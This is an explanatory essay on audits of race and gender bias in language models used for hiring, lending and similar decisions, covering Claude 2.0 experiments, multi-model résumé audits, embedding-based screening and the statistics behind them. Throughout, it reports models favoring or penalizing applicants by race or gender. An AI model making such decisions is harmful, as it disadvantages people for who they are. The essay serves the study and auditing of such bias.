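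The direction is the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers. A user who tested only for harm to Black applicants would have missed the disadvantage to white applicants.

Later work on other kinds of questions also found weaker effects when demographics were conveyed by cues rather than stated. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) scored the free-text answers of several models for bias, once with the attribute stated and once with cues such as names. The scores were about 40% lower with cues, averaged over all models and attributes.

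### How much weaker should names be?

If a model reacts only to the race it perceives, the effect with names should equal the effect with stated race multiplied by the rate at which the model recognizes race from names. This simple estimate doesn't account for the reference group's names, which the model can also misread.

Let D be the score for Black people when the text states race. Let r be the share of Black names that the model perceives as Black, and f the share of white names that it mistakes for Black ones. On average, the Black names then shift the log-odds by r × D and the white names by f × D. The experiment measures the difference:

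effect of names = (r − f) × D

How much of the stated effect the names preserve therefore depends on how much more often the model takes the Black names for Black than the white ones. If it took 80% of the Black names for Black, but also 20% of the white ones, the names would preserve only 60% of the stated effect.

Tamkin and colleagues did not ask Claude 2.0 what it inferred from the names, but they did ask people. Raters saw 198 filled-in questions and said which race or ethnicity they thought most people would associate with the name. They recognized every white name as white, so f is zero for all the other groups and r does all the work. The last column shows what dilution would do to a stated score of 0.50, a round number chosen for illustration:

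| Names | Share that raters recognized | Predicted score with names if the stated score is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 100% | 0.50 |
| Hispanic | 86.7% | 0.43 |
| Native American | 75.0% | 0.38 |
| Black | 57.8% | 0.29 |

Raters had trouble with Black names such as Jada Williams and Naomi Green, which are not very distinctive. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the low score for Black names, and the calculation supports this explanation. Dilution would cut the effect for Black names by more than 40%, which could easily make a significant result insignificant. The 57.8% figure is imprecise. If the ratings were spread evenly over the five groups, each group's rate is based on about 40 ratings, and the standard error for Black names is about 8 points.

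The same reasoning applies to gender. Raters identified the intended gender of all the women's names and 89.9% of the men's, but only 39.4% of those meant to be non-binary, such as Ocean. Up to a tenth of the men's names could also have seemed non-binary, so raters read the non-binary names as non-binary 29 to 39 points more often than the men's. The raters saw only the names, but the model also saw pronouns, so it probably did better.

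Dilution can't explain, however, why Claude 2.0 favored Asian applicants less when race was signaled by names than when it was stated, unless the model was much worse than people at recognizing Asian names. Raters recognized all the Asian and white names, so a model that perceived names as people do should have favored Asian applicants equally in both cases.

That is possible but unlikely. People's recognition rates are only a stand-in for the model's, which could be higher or lower. If Claude 2.0 recognized names as well as the four models in *AgentFairBench*, which recognized every name on a different list, then r was close to 1 for every group and dilution explains almost none of the drop, even for Black names.

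The remaining possible explanations are that names carry other associations, such as class, which may offset part of the preference, and that the model reacts to the explicit mention of race itself. A model could recognize Jalen Washington as a Black man's name and still react differently to the words "Black male".

The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a small addition could. Researchers could ask the model which race each name suggests, use the model's own values of r and f, and check how much of the drop remains. They could also state the race alongside the name, which would keep the name's other associations and remove any doubt about race.

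### Faults in the stated questions

The comparison also assumes that the stated prompts differ only in the demographics. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that most of the published prompts differ in other ways too. When they deleted the word for race from sets of five prompts that shared a question, age and gender, the texts in 91% of the sets were still not identical.

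The prompts differ in more than demographics because a language model filled the blanks and tidied up the grammar of each one separately. In a question about joining the military, it described the 60-year-old white man as "old", the Black woman of the same age as "young", and the Asian man as "not traditionally young". Pronouns changed partway through the text in almost a quarter of the prompts about men and women, but in hardly any of those about non-binary people. The prompts also contained well over a thousand spelling errors, some of which were more common for certain groups. A difference in Claude 2.0's answers could therefore come from the model that wrote the prompts rather than from the model under test.

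Christian and Mazor discarded five of the 70 questions. In two of them, "yes" is bad for the person: whether a company should block someone's calls, and whether it should permanently suspend an account. A model that favors Black people would say "yes" to these less often for them, which would be scored as bias against them. If the preference is equally strong on every question, the measured average is (68 − 2) / 70 of the true one, or about 94%, so this mistake has little effect on the average. In another question, the gender is the therapist's but the race is the patient's.

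Claude 2.0's negative score for older people is harder to interpret than its scores for race and gender. The prompts include a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher and a 100-year-old who hopes to enlist in the military. The law requires the military to reject the 100-year-old, so a model that does so lowers the score for older people even though that decision isn't prejudiced. Christian and Mazor removed age altogether because they decided they could not separate legitimate from illegitimate reasons for considering it.

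To remove these faults, they rebuilt 65 of the questions from fixed templates, so that only the words for race and gender and the matching pronouns change. They also wrote a version of each that mentions neither race nor gender and calls the person "they". They then tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Adding race and gender to the regression improved its predictions significantly for both models, and both favored Black people. The preference that Tamkin and colleagues found with stated race therefore also appears in other models when the wording is controlled, but the sloppy wording may still have affected Claude 2.0.

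Nobody has checked the named version in the same detail. A language model also rewrote those prompts, with more freedom because it had to add a name and pronouns. Accidental differences in wording could therefore vary between the two versions and contribute to the gap between them.

### Race compared with a change of wording

Rewording a question often changes a model's answer, even when the meaning stays the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that a test for discrimination should account for this. Replacing "white" with "Black" changes the wording as well as the race, so to count as evidence of discrimination, its effect on the answer should be larger than that of an edit of the same length that keeps the meaning.

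They tried this on the 70 questions with stated demographics, using two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. For each of 14 changes to the reference person's race, gender or age, they also paraphrased the original text, altering about as many tokens. Before any comparison with paraphrases, the larger model showed sizable preferences, with scores of +1.00 for Black people, +0.70 for non-binary people and −0.72 for people aged 100. The smaller model's score for Black people was +0.25. These scores resemble the patterns in Claude 2.0. But none of the 14 changes affected either model's answers significantly more than the paraphrases did.

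The test compares how far the answers move, regardless of direction, so it can't show that the discrimination was never real. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 1.5 in half of the questions and lowers them by 1.5 in the other half, while stating that the person is Black raises them by 1.0 in every question. The paraphrase moves each answer further, but its effects average to zero, while stating race benefits every Black applicant.

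The discrimination score measures this average. Yang and colleagues have a test that takes direction into account, and it detected even small gender biases in a different task, guessing people's occupations from their biographies. They did not use it on the 70 questions because each change there compares one category with a single reference person, which fits the test less well. They also stress that a result for Llama 3.1 doesn't contradict the one for Claude 2.0.

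Their result does show that a single pair of answers proves little. If Llama answers "no" for a white applicant and "yes" for an otherwise identical Black one, a trivial change of wording might have changed the answer too. Only the average over many questions can reveal a preference. Tamkin and colleagues partly address this concern with their six rewrites, since the preferences kept the same direction in every style, but they did not measure how much the answers changed when only the style did.

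The same concern applies to names. A fair comparison of the two versions would need a baseline for each. The stated version could use paraphrases, and the version with names could use swaps between names of the same race, as Kong's test of a search system did.

### Where the preference might come from

Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why Claude 2.0 favored women and people who were not white, but they did not test either. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and the raters may have had different views from the median American voter. Or the developer may have collected training examples to counteract racism and sexism, and the model may have learned from them to favor those groups in general.

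Demir and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, have since tested the stage of training at which both would operate. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person, so that it would start with as little bias as possible. Then they applied ordinary reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and the first model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

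The answers earned higher scores from the scoring model, but the gap between groups grew on the questions that stated race and gender. The scoring model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. Training only compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus applied equally to every answer would have no effect. But if the scoring model gives higher scores to one kind of answer for one group and a different kind for another, the model under training learns to treat the groups differently. Demir and colleagues tried four ways of preventing this, all of which slowed the growth of the gap without stopping it.

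This experiment makes training on human preferences a plausible source of what Claude 2.0 did, and it shows that a gap can grow without training examples designed to counteract racism. It doesn't settle which of the two guesses is right. It used one small model and one scoring model, and a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference for Black people. Anthropic's training data and methods in 2023 also differed from those in the experiment.

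### Telling the model not to discriminate

Tamkin and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences by adding instructions to the prompt. In the simplest, they told Claude 2.0 that it was "really important" that demographics not influence the decision, writing "really" once, twice or four times. In another, they told it that the user did not support affirmative action. They also tried asking it to think aloud about how to avoid bias before answering, and in one version of this request they warned it that it tended to favor groups that had suffered discrimination in the past.

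Two instructions worked especially well. One said that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences for the user. The other said that the profile included demographic details only because of a technical quirk, that using them was illegal, and that the model should decide as if they had been left out. Either one lowered the average score over seven attributes to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 54%. Tamkin and colleagues do not say whether they ignored the signs of the scores when averaging. If they did not, the negative score for age would have partly offset the positive scores, and the average would understate the discrimination.

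An instruction could also reduce discrimination by making the model give everybody the same answer, which would be useless. To check for this, the researchers calculated the correlation between the decisions with and without each instruction. It was about 92% for the two best instructions, so Claude 2.0 still ranked the cases nearly the same way.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the decisions stayed the same. If an instruction raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 2 in every case, the correlation would be 100%, but many people would get a "yes" instead of a "no". The comparison is also with the model's original decisions, which were biased. It would be better to compare with the decisions the model makes when it doesn't know the person's race or gender.

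Christian and Mazor applied that standard with their rebuilt questions and shorter instructions. Telling the models not to discriminate, or to ignore race and gender, only partly reduced the differences between groups, and both models continued to favor Black people. The instructions also moved the answers further from those the models gave when they didn't know race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance was 3.85 in log-odds with no instruction and 4.85 with an instruction not to discriminate. GPT-4.1 also couldn't work out what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. When they asked it to, the distance rose to 9.24.

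Tamkin and colleagues note that even in the original experiment, the scores varied about as much between rewrites of the questions in different styles as between instructions. An instruction tested on a formal list of facts may therefore give a different result with emotional prompts.

Because people disagree about affirmative action, Tamkin and colleagues don't argue that developers should always remove positive discrimination. Their accompanying policy memo describes instructions as a "dial" that lets others control how much positive discrimination remains. Anthropic also states that it does not endorse or permit using its models to automate the kinds of high-risk decisions in the study.

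It's unclear whether instructions to reduce discrimination work when names signal race and gender. Tamkin and colleagues report one set of scores for the instructions without specifying, in the text or captions, whether the prompts stated race and gender, used names, or did both. The wording of the most effective instructions, which tell the model to imagine a profile without protected characteristics, best suits stated attributes. If a profile says "Black male", the details to disregard are explicit. If it gives only the name Jalen Washington, the model would first have to identify the name as a signal of race and gender, then disregard anything else it associates with the name. Later experiments found that similar instructions can fail with realistic hiring prompts that include applicants' names and more information about the job.

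## Résumé audits that use names alone

Software that screens résumés normally receives an applicant's name but no statement of race, so most audits of models as recruiters use names. Their results differ on which group the models favor. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that models strongly favored White names over Black ones. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants for teaching jobs somewhat higher than White ones. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found that models favored women of both races and penalized Black men.

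One possible explanation is that newer models discriminate in the opposite direction from older ones. Gao and colleagues concluded this in June 2026 after giving the same pairs of résumés to fourteen models, but only one of those models was old, and other audits of it got different results.

### Counting the pairs that differ

Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, from a mix of firms similar to that in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. For each advertisement they created four pairs of fictitious candidates, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names, which came from the lists used in the two best-known audits of human employers. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to offering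 a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero.

Each pair then has one of four outcomes. Suppose a model produced these results for 1,000 pairs:

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| White name: yes | 400 | 70 |
| White name: no | 40 | 490 |

The model called back 470 candidates with White names and 440 with Black names, a gap of 3 percentage points. The 400 pairs with two callbacks raise both rates equally, and the 490 pairs with none raise neither. Only the 110 pairs with different answers produce the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White name got a "yes", c the number in which only the Black name did, and n the number of all pairs, then

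gap = (b − c) / n = (70 − 40) / 1,000 = 0.030

To get the standard error, score each pair as +1, −1 or 0 and treat the gap as the average score:

standard error = √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n = √(0.110 − 0.0009) / √1,000 ≈ 0.010

The gap is almost three standard errors from zero. If the White and Black names had been on unrelated résumés, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points, and chance could easily have produced the same gap. Pairing helps because a weak résumé usually gets a "no" under both names, so differences in quality between résumés add no noise.

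Gao and colleagues judged significance with McNemar's test, which checks whether b and c differ by more than would be likely if a coin flip decided which name in each mismatched pair got the "yes". The test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), or 7.6 in this example, and chance alone would push it above 3.84 about one time in twenty. The formula doesn't contain n, so the same 70 and 40 mismatches among 100,000 pairs would be just as significant, although the gap would be only 0.03 points.

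### Fourteen models

In the results below, a positive gap means that the model favored White names.

| Model | Released | Called back | b | c | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
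| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 |
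| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

(The paper lists Claude Haiku 4.5 under October 2024, a year too early.)

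GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names. All thirteen later models showed the opposite preference, which was statistically significant in nine of them, or seven after correcting for the testing of fourteen models. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

Percentage-point gaps are hard to compare between models that call back very different shares of applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo, which answered "yes" for 91% of candidates, rejected about 10% of those with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. Measured in odds, its preference for White names was roughly twice as strong as Llama-3.1-8B's preference for Black names, even though Llama's percentage-point gap was larger.

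The smaller gaps are less certain than they appear in the table because the intervals account for differences between job postings but not between names. If callback rates for individual names within a group had a standard deviation of 2 points, and each group had 40 names, the choice of names alone would add a standard error of about 0.45 points. Gaps of 0.4 or 0.7 points would then no longer be significant, but those for GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-5.1 would be. The thirteen negative gaps are also not independent evidence, because every model was tested with names from the same lists and any peculiarity of those lists could push all the gaps in the same direction.

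GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of candidates in the race audit and 45% in the gender audit, although both used the same postings and the same kind of profile. This unexplained gap is probably too large to be caused by the names, so something else may have changed between the two runs.

### Is the age of the model the reason?

Gao and colleagues suggest that models pick up a preference for White names from their original training text. In their account, later training, in which developers shape how a model behaves, pushed the models of 2024 toward favoring minorities and has since moved some of them closer to neutral. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it, for example by comparing a model before and after the later training. They also included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so they can't tell whether models changed between generations or that model was unusual.

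Other audits indicate that models from 2023 did not generally favor White applicants. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favored people explicitly described as Black. Six of the eight models that Gaebler and colleagues audited also predate 2024, including GPT-3.5.

For that audit, the researchers used the résumés and transcribed video interviews of 801 of the Texas applicants. They changed the names, titles and pronouns, and chose each college at random from three large, diverse Texas universities. Each model first summarized the candidate's qualifications and then gave scores from 1 to 5, ending with an overall hiring recommendation. Most models rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above White ones. The differences by race were smaller for the two models from Mistral.

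An and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing the work history, education and skills at random from real distributions, and gave each résumé a name that signaled race and gender. The model scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The comparison relies on random assignment and a large sample rather than on paired résumés. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

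The three audits therefore found three different patterns in models called GPT-3.5:

| Audit | What the model had to do | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no for entry-level jobs | Favored men | Favored White names |
| An and colleagues | Score invented résumés from 0 to 100 | Favored women | Favored Black women over White women, but White men over Black men |
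| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Favored women | Favored Black, Hispanic and Asian names |

OpenAI served several versions of GPT-3.5, which could explain some of these differences but not all of them. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits that disagreed even though they tested the same dated version. One found extensive bias by race and gender. The other found no bias by either, but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

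Gaebler and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for their result by rerunning GPT-3.5 without asking for a summary, without the interviews, with reworded instructions, and with a mostly White district in West Virginia in place of the diverse one in Texas. Women and minorities still scored higher. The audits also differ in their names, résumés, occupations and rating scales. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that comparing studies that differ in so many ways can't show how much any one choice matters.

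The results for newer models don't fully agree either. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), researchers describe the journal version of their 361,000-résumé study, which added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70B. All five models favored women, and most scored Black men below White men. The four added models date from 2024, when the reversal should already have happened.

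The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because Gao and colleagues report the race gap for men and women together. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.16 points higher than White women and Black men 0.30 points lower than White men. Averaged over both genders, Black candidates scored 0.07 points lower. A model that penalizes Black men could still show no race gap, or even a small preference for Black names, in an audit that combines the genders.

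Researchers could easily test the generational explanation by giving the 24,024 pairs to more models from 2023. Mistral 7B and Mixtral, both from that year, have public weights, so researchers can run the original versions even if the developer has since changed or withdrawn them. If most such models favored White names on these résumés, the case for a reversal would be much stronger. So far, the evidence shows only that, on these résumés and with this question, GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names and none of thirteen newer models did.

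### From scores to jobs

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a gap as small as 0.30 on a scale of 100 would result if about 6 in 100 Black men scored five points lower than they would have with a White man's name. It doesn't mean that the model marked every Black man down slightly.

Whether these score differences affect who gets an interview depends on the cutoff. An and colleagues calculated the effect of advancing everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates. Compared with a similar White man, a Black man would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance, a White woman 1.4 points more likely, and a Black woman 1.7 points more likely. These effects are of the same order as the larger gaps in the fourteen-model audit.

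### What a share of tests hides

Wilson and Caliskan reported a much more dramatic figure: the models preferred White names in 85.1% of tests. This percentage measures something else.

Wilson and Caliskan studied embedding models, which convert a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. An employer could use such a model to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description and read only those at the top. The researchers simulated this with three models, 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put 80 first names on each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to it.

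They then tested, for each model and occupation, whether one racial group appeared among the selected résumés significantly more often than the other. This makes 27 tests, and White names won 23 of them. (The shares they give for the other outcomes, 8.6% for Black names and 6.3% for no difference, don't correspond to whole numbers of tests.)

A group wins a test whenever its lead is statistically significant, and in a large sample a tiny lead is enough. For accountants, 133 résumés with 80 names each make 10,640 documents, and selecting the top 10% for each of 99 job descriptions gives about 105,000 selections. If the test treats these as independent, White names would win with 50.3% of the selections, and the share of tests won would be the same as if they had received 90%.

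Readers can easily mistake the share of tests in which a group's names were ahead for the share of that group's résumés that were selected. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a plain-language summary of their study, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write that résumés with Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time" compared with those with White men's names. In the original study, 0% is the share of tests in which Black men's names were ahead, so the models may still have selected many résumés with those names.

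In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then repeated each choice with the names swapped. Women's names won 56.9% of the choices, and the preference for them was statistically significant in every model.

The result for White names also depended on how common the names were. In the main analysis, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to match the ratio of the White population to the Black population. When they instead chose White names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and Black names were favored in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

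Real White applicants tend to have more common names, so the first version is closer to what a Black applicant would face. But a model that preferred common names would produce the same result without responding to race. The second version controls for how common the names are, and most of the preference for White names disappears. Few audits include this control, so differences in how common the names on their lists are could explain some of the disagreement between audits.

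### How long an audit stays valid

New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, although the company that hosts the underlying model can change it at any time after the audit. Facchini examined whether results last that long by repeating the audit of startup funding decisions over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in total.

Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. The prompts were identical, but its pattern of nine effects, covering the founder's gender, origin and university, differed significantly between the two dates (p = 0.005, with names as the unit of analysis). No single effect changed significantly after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence supports only a change in the overall pattern. The preference for women was 0.18 standard deviations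 in 2025 and 0.22 in 2026, a difference no larger than the one between two runs five weeks apart.

The companies' replacement models differed from their predecessors in all four cases. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities at a rate 7 percentage points higher than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. With its replacement, the gap in the funding rate grew to 33 points, while the gap in the amount among funded founders shrank to about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the preference had weakened.

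The direction of the models' preferences was more stable over time than the size. In all sixteen runs, across five companies, the models favored women and graduates of elite universities. An old audit may therefore still indicate which group a company's models tend to favor, even when its estimate of the size of the preference is out of date. However, Facchini repeated each run at most once, so it isn't clear how much a model's results vary when the company hasn't changed anything.

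Employers may not learn that a model has changed. Companies promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases where Facchini could check whether the promise was kept, the company gave three months instead of six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in a changelog. Facchini recommends recording which version produced each answer and repeating an audit whenever the model changes, rather than once a year. An employer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers decides when that model changes.

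A hosted model may change between its release and the researchers' tests, so a table that compares model generations by release date doesn't necessarily show how each model behaved when it was released.

### What a gap of zero can mean

Four of the fourteen models in the audit by Gao and colleagues showed no significant race gap. For GPT-5.4-mini, the interval for the gap runs from −0.48 to +0.21 points, so switching from one group of names to the other probably changes its callback rate by less than half a point. The model may treat Black and White applicants alike, or it may not have inferred race from the names.

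How large an effect could go unnoticed depends on how reliably the model infers race from names. Suppose a model classifies Black names as Black 90 percentage points more often than it classifies White names as Black, and responds only to race. Dividing the interval by 0.9 then gives the possible effect of perceived race, from −0.5 to +0.2 points. If the difference in recognition is only 30 points, the range becomes −1.6 to +0.7, which is wide enough to include a preference as large as GLM-5.1's. Gao and colleagues report no recognition check, so readers can't tell which range applies.

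Using names that people have rated reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a model's associations with the names may differ from people's. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their names from such ratings and planned 36 comparisons between groups in hiring, lending and medical triage. None showed a significant difference after correction, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

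Asking the model directly for a candidate's race, as Gaebler and colleagues did, is better evidence but not conclusive. When the answers didn't match the intended group, it was usually because a weaker model wrote nonsense or refused to name a race. A refusal doesn't show that the model failed to recognize the race. A model that answers correctly may still not consider race when it has to judge a candidate in one word.

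A gap near zero can also hide many decisions that depend on the name. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b both have a gap of −0.16 points because each favored the Black name in 39 more pairs than it favored the other name. But Llama gave the two candidates different answers in 895 pairs, and GPT-oss did so in 2,803. When GPT-oss called back at least one candidate in a pair, it rejected the other about six times in ten, although their qualifications were identical.

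Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested how much a candidate's score varies when only the name on the résumé changes. One model wrote a sentence about how well the candidate suited a job, and a second model scored the candidate from that sentence alone. The researchers repeated this with eight names for each résumé, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. With GPT-4o-mini as the second model, average scores didn't differ significantly between the groups, but for 14% of résumés, the highest and lowest of the eight scores were at least two points apart on a ten-point scale.

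Much of the change after a name swap may be noise rather than a response to the name. The researchers also ran each prompt twice with the same name, and the wording of the sentence sometimes changed a lot. Between 72% and 88% of the cases with unusually large changes after a name swap also had unusually large changes when the name stayed the same. An audit that runs each application only once can't separate noise from the effect of the name, even at a temperature of zero, because the software that runs the models isn't perfectly repeatable.

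A comparison between groups also misses any effect they share, because the gap between them can be zero even when adding a name lowers every group's score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) includes résumés without names as a control. On an underqualified résumé for a fraud-related job, one Gemini model scored the versions with Black, Hispanic and White names all lower than the version with no name.

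Researchers can check whether a model has overlooked the names by adding a version of each résumé that also states the applicant's race. If there is still no gap, equal treatment is the more likely explanation.

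## Gender stated, named, or left in the wording of a résumé

Applicants use language models to write their résumés, and employers use language models to screen those résumés. If the prompt indicates that the applicant is a woman, the model may write her résumé in wording that reflects her gender. A screening model may then respond to that wording even if its own prompt doesn't state her gender.

*Automating Inequality?* (2026), a paper in the journal PNAS by researchers at Bocconi University, measures both steps. Most audits that use only names found that models favor women. The Bocconi study found almost no difference on average, because women did worse in some occupations and men in others. Two other 2026 studies that also vary how gender reaches the model found, like most name-only audits, that models tend to choose women.

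### Separating the writing from the screening

The Bocconi team had six models write résumés for 98 occupations in the US labor market, changing only the applicant's gender. The models then scored the applicants and suggested a salary for each. The six were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek 3.2, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026). They wrote 35,280 résumés, 60 per occupation from each model. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), a plan registered before the study, has three versions of the request: one says the job seeker is a woman, one says the job seeker is a man, and one doesn't state a gender.

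When the applicant was identified as a woman, models writing her résumé more often mentioned friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties. These qualities rarely lead to a promotion. If the woman's résumé gets a lower score, the reason could be the different text or the effect of her gender on the screening model. To separate the two, the researchers had the models score the same document again with the stated gender swapped.

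An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model writes one résumé for a man and one for a woman, and a screening model scores each of them under both labels:

| | Screener told "man" | Screener told "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| Résumé written for a woman | 74.2 | 73.0 |

Let S(d, g) be the score of a document written for gender d and labeled with gender g. The whole gap between the woman's application and the man's is then

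S(w, w) − S(m, m) = [S(w, w) − S(w, m)] + [S(w, m) − S(m, m)]

−2.0 = −1.2 + −0.8

The first bracket compares two scores of the same document, so it measures bias in screening. The second compares two documents under the same label, so it measures the effect of the writing. The split depends slightly on which résumé's label the researcher swaps. Swapping the label on the man's résumé instead makes each part −1.0, because in this example the gender label changes the screening model's score slightly more on the woman's résumé.

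In the actual experiment, models scored the same document differently when the label changed, and their own choice of wording also affected the score. In a seminar abstract on an earlier round of the work, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) had reported that the bias against women grew when models both wrote and screened the applications.

An audit that swaps names on the same résumé measures only the first bracket, while this design also measures the second. A woman whose résumé was written by a model may face the second as well, and the employer's own software would pass a name-swap test.

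### Guessing gender from the wording

The researchers also deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender from the résumés. They then trained a separate program to guess which gender a model had been writing for. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing if there were equal numbers of men and women.

The dilution formula for names also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap remains when only such wording signals gender. If the program was equally accurate for both genders, it recognized 81% of the women's résumés and mistook 19% of the men's for women's, a difference of 62 points. A screening model that detected gender from the wording equally well, and reacted only to gender, would therefore show 62% of the gap that it shows when the text states gender. The same formula gives 58% for the Black names in the Claude 2.0 experiment, if the model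 recognized them as often as people did.

A real screening model might detect gender less well, since nobody has trained it on thousands of labeled examples. It could also react to the wording without inferring gender. A model that scores "decisive" above "friendly" for an engineer would give the résumés written for women lower scores even if it classified every applicant as a man.

The 81% is also more a measure of the models that wrote the résumés than of women. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure how accurately an employer could identify the gender of real applicants. The requests differed only in gender, so any systematic difference in the text had to come from what the model associates with men and women. When the researchers supplied details of the applicant's education and experience, the résumés differed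 less by gender.

Real résumés have their own signals of gender, which come from people's lives. In Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, researchers who tested ChatGPT on résumés call it "near-impossible to gender-blind a CV" because gender affects how people talk, where they work and what they study. The Texas teaching applications still revealed gender after redaction, which supports this. Deleting a name therefore only partly hides gender, whoever wrote the résumé.

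### An average that hides two gaps

In occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where they hold more than 80%, women scored higher by about as much. The average over all occupations was close to zero. A simplified example with two occupations shows how that happens:

| | Men's average score | Women's average score | Women minus men |
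|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 75 | 73 | −2 |
| Dental hygienist | 73 | 75 | +2 |
| Average of the two | 74 | 74 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the model treats men and women alike, although it does so in neither occupation.

Using realistic numbers of applicants wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose 95 men and 5 women apply to be electricians, and 5 men and 95 women apply to be dental hygienists. The average score over both occupations is 74.9 for each gender. Most people of each gender apply for the job in which the model favors them. The model puts only the five female electrician applicants and the five male dental hygienist applicants at a disadvantage.

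The average also depends on which occupations the researchers include. If 5% and 90% are typical shares of women in the two groups of occupations, and the gap changes linearly between them, it rises by about 0.64 points for every 10-point increase in the share of women and crosses zero at 47.5%. Women would then be 1.1% behind in a sample of occupations with an average share of 30% and 1.1% ahead in one with an average of 65%, so the same model could pass or fail an audit depending on the occupations chosen.

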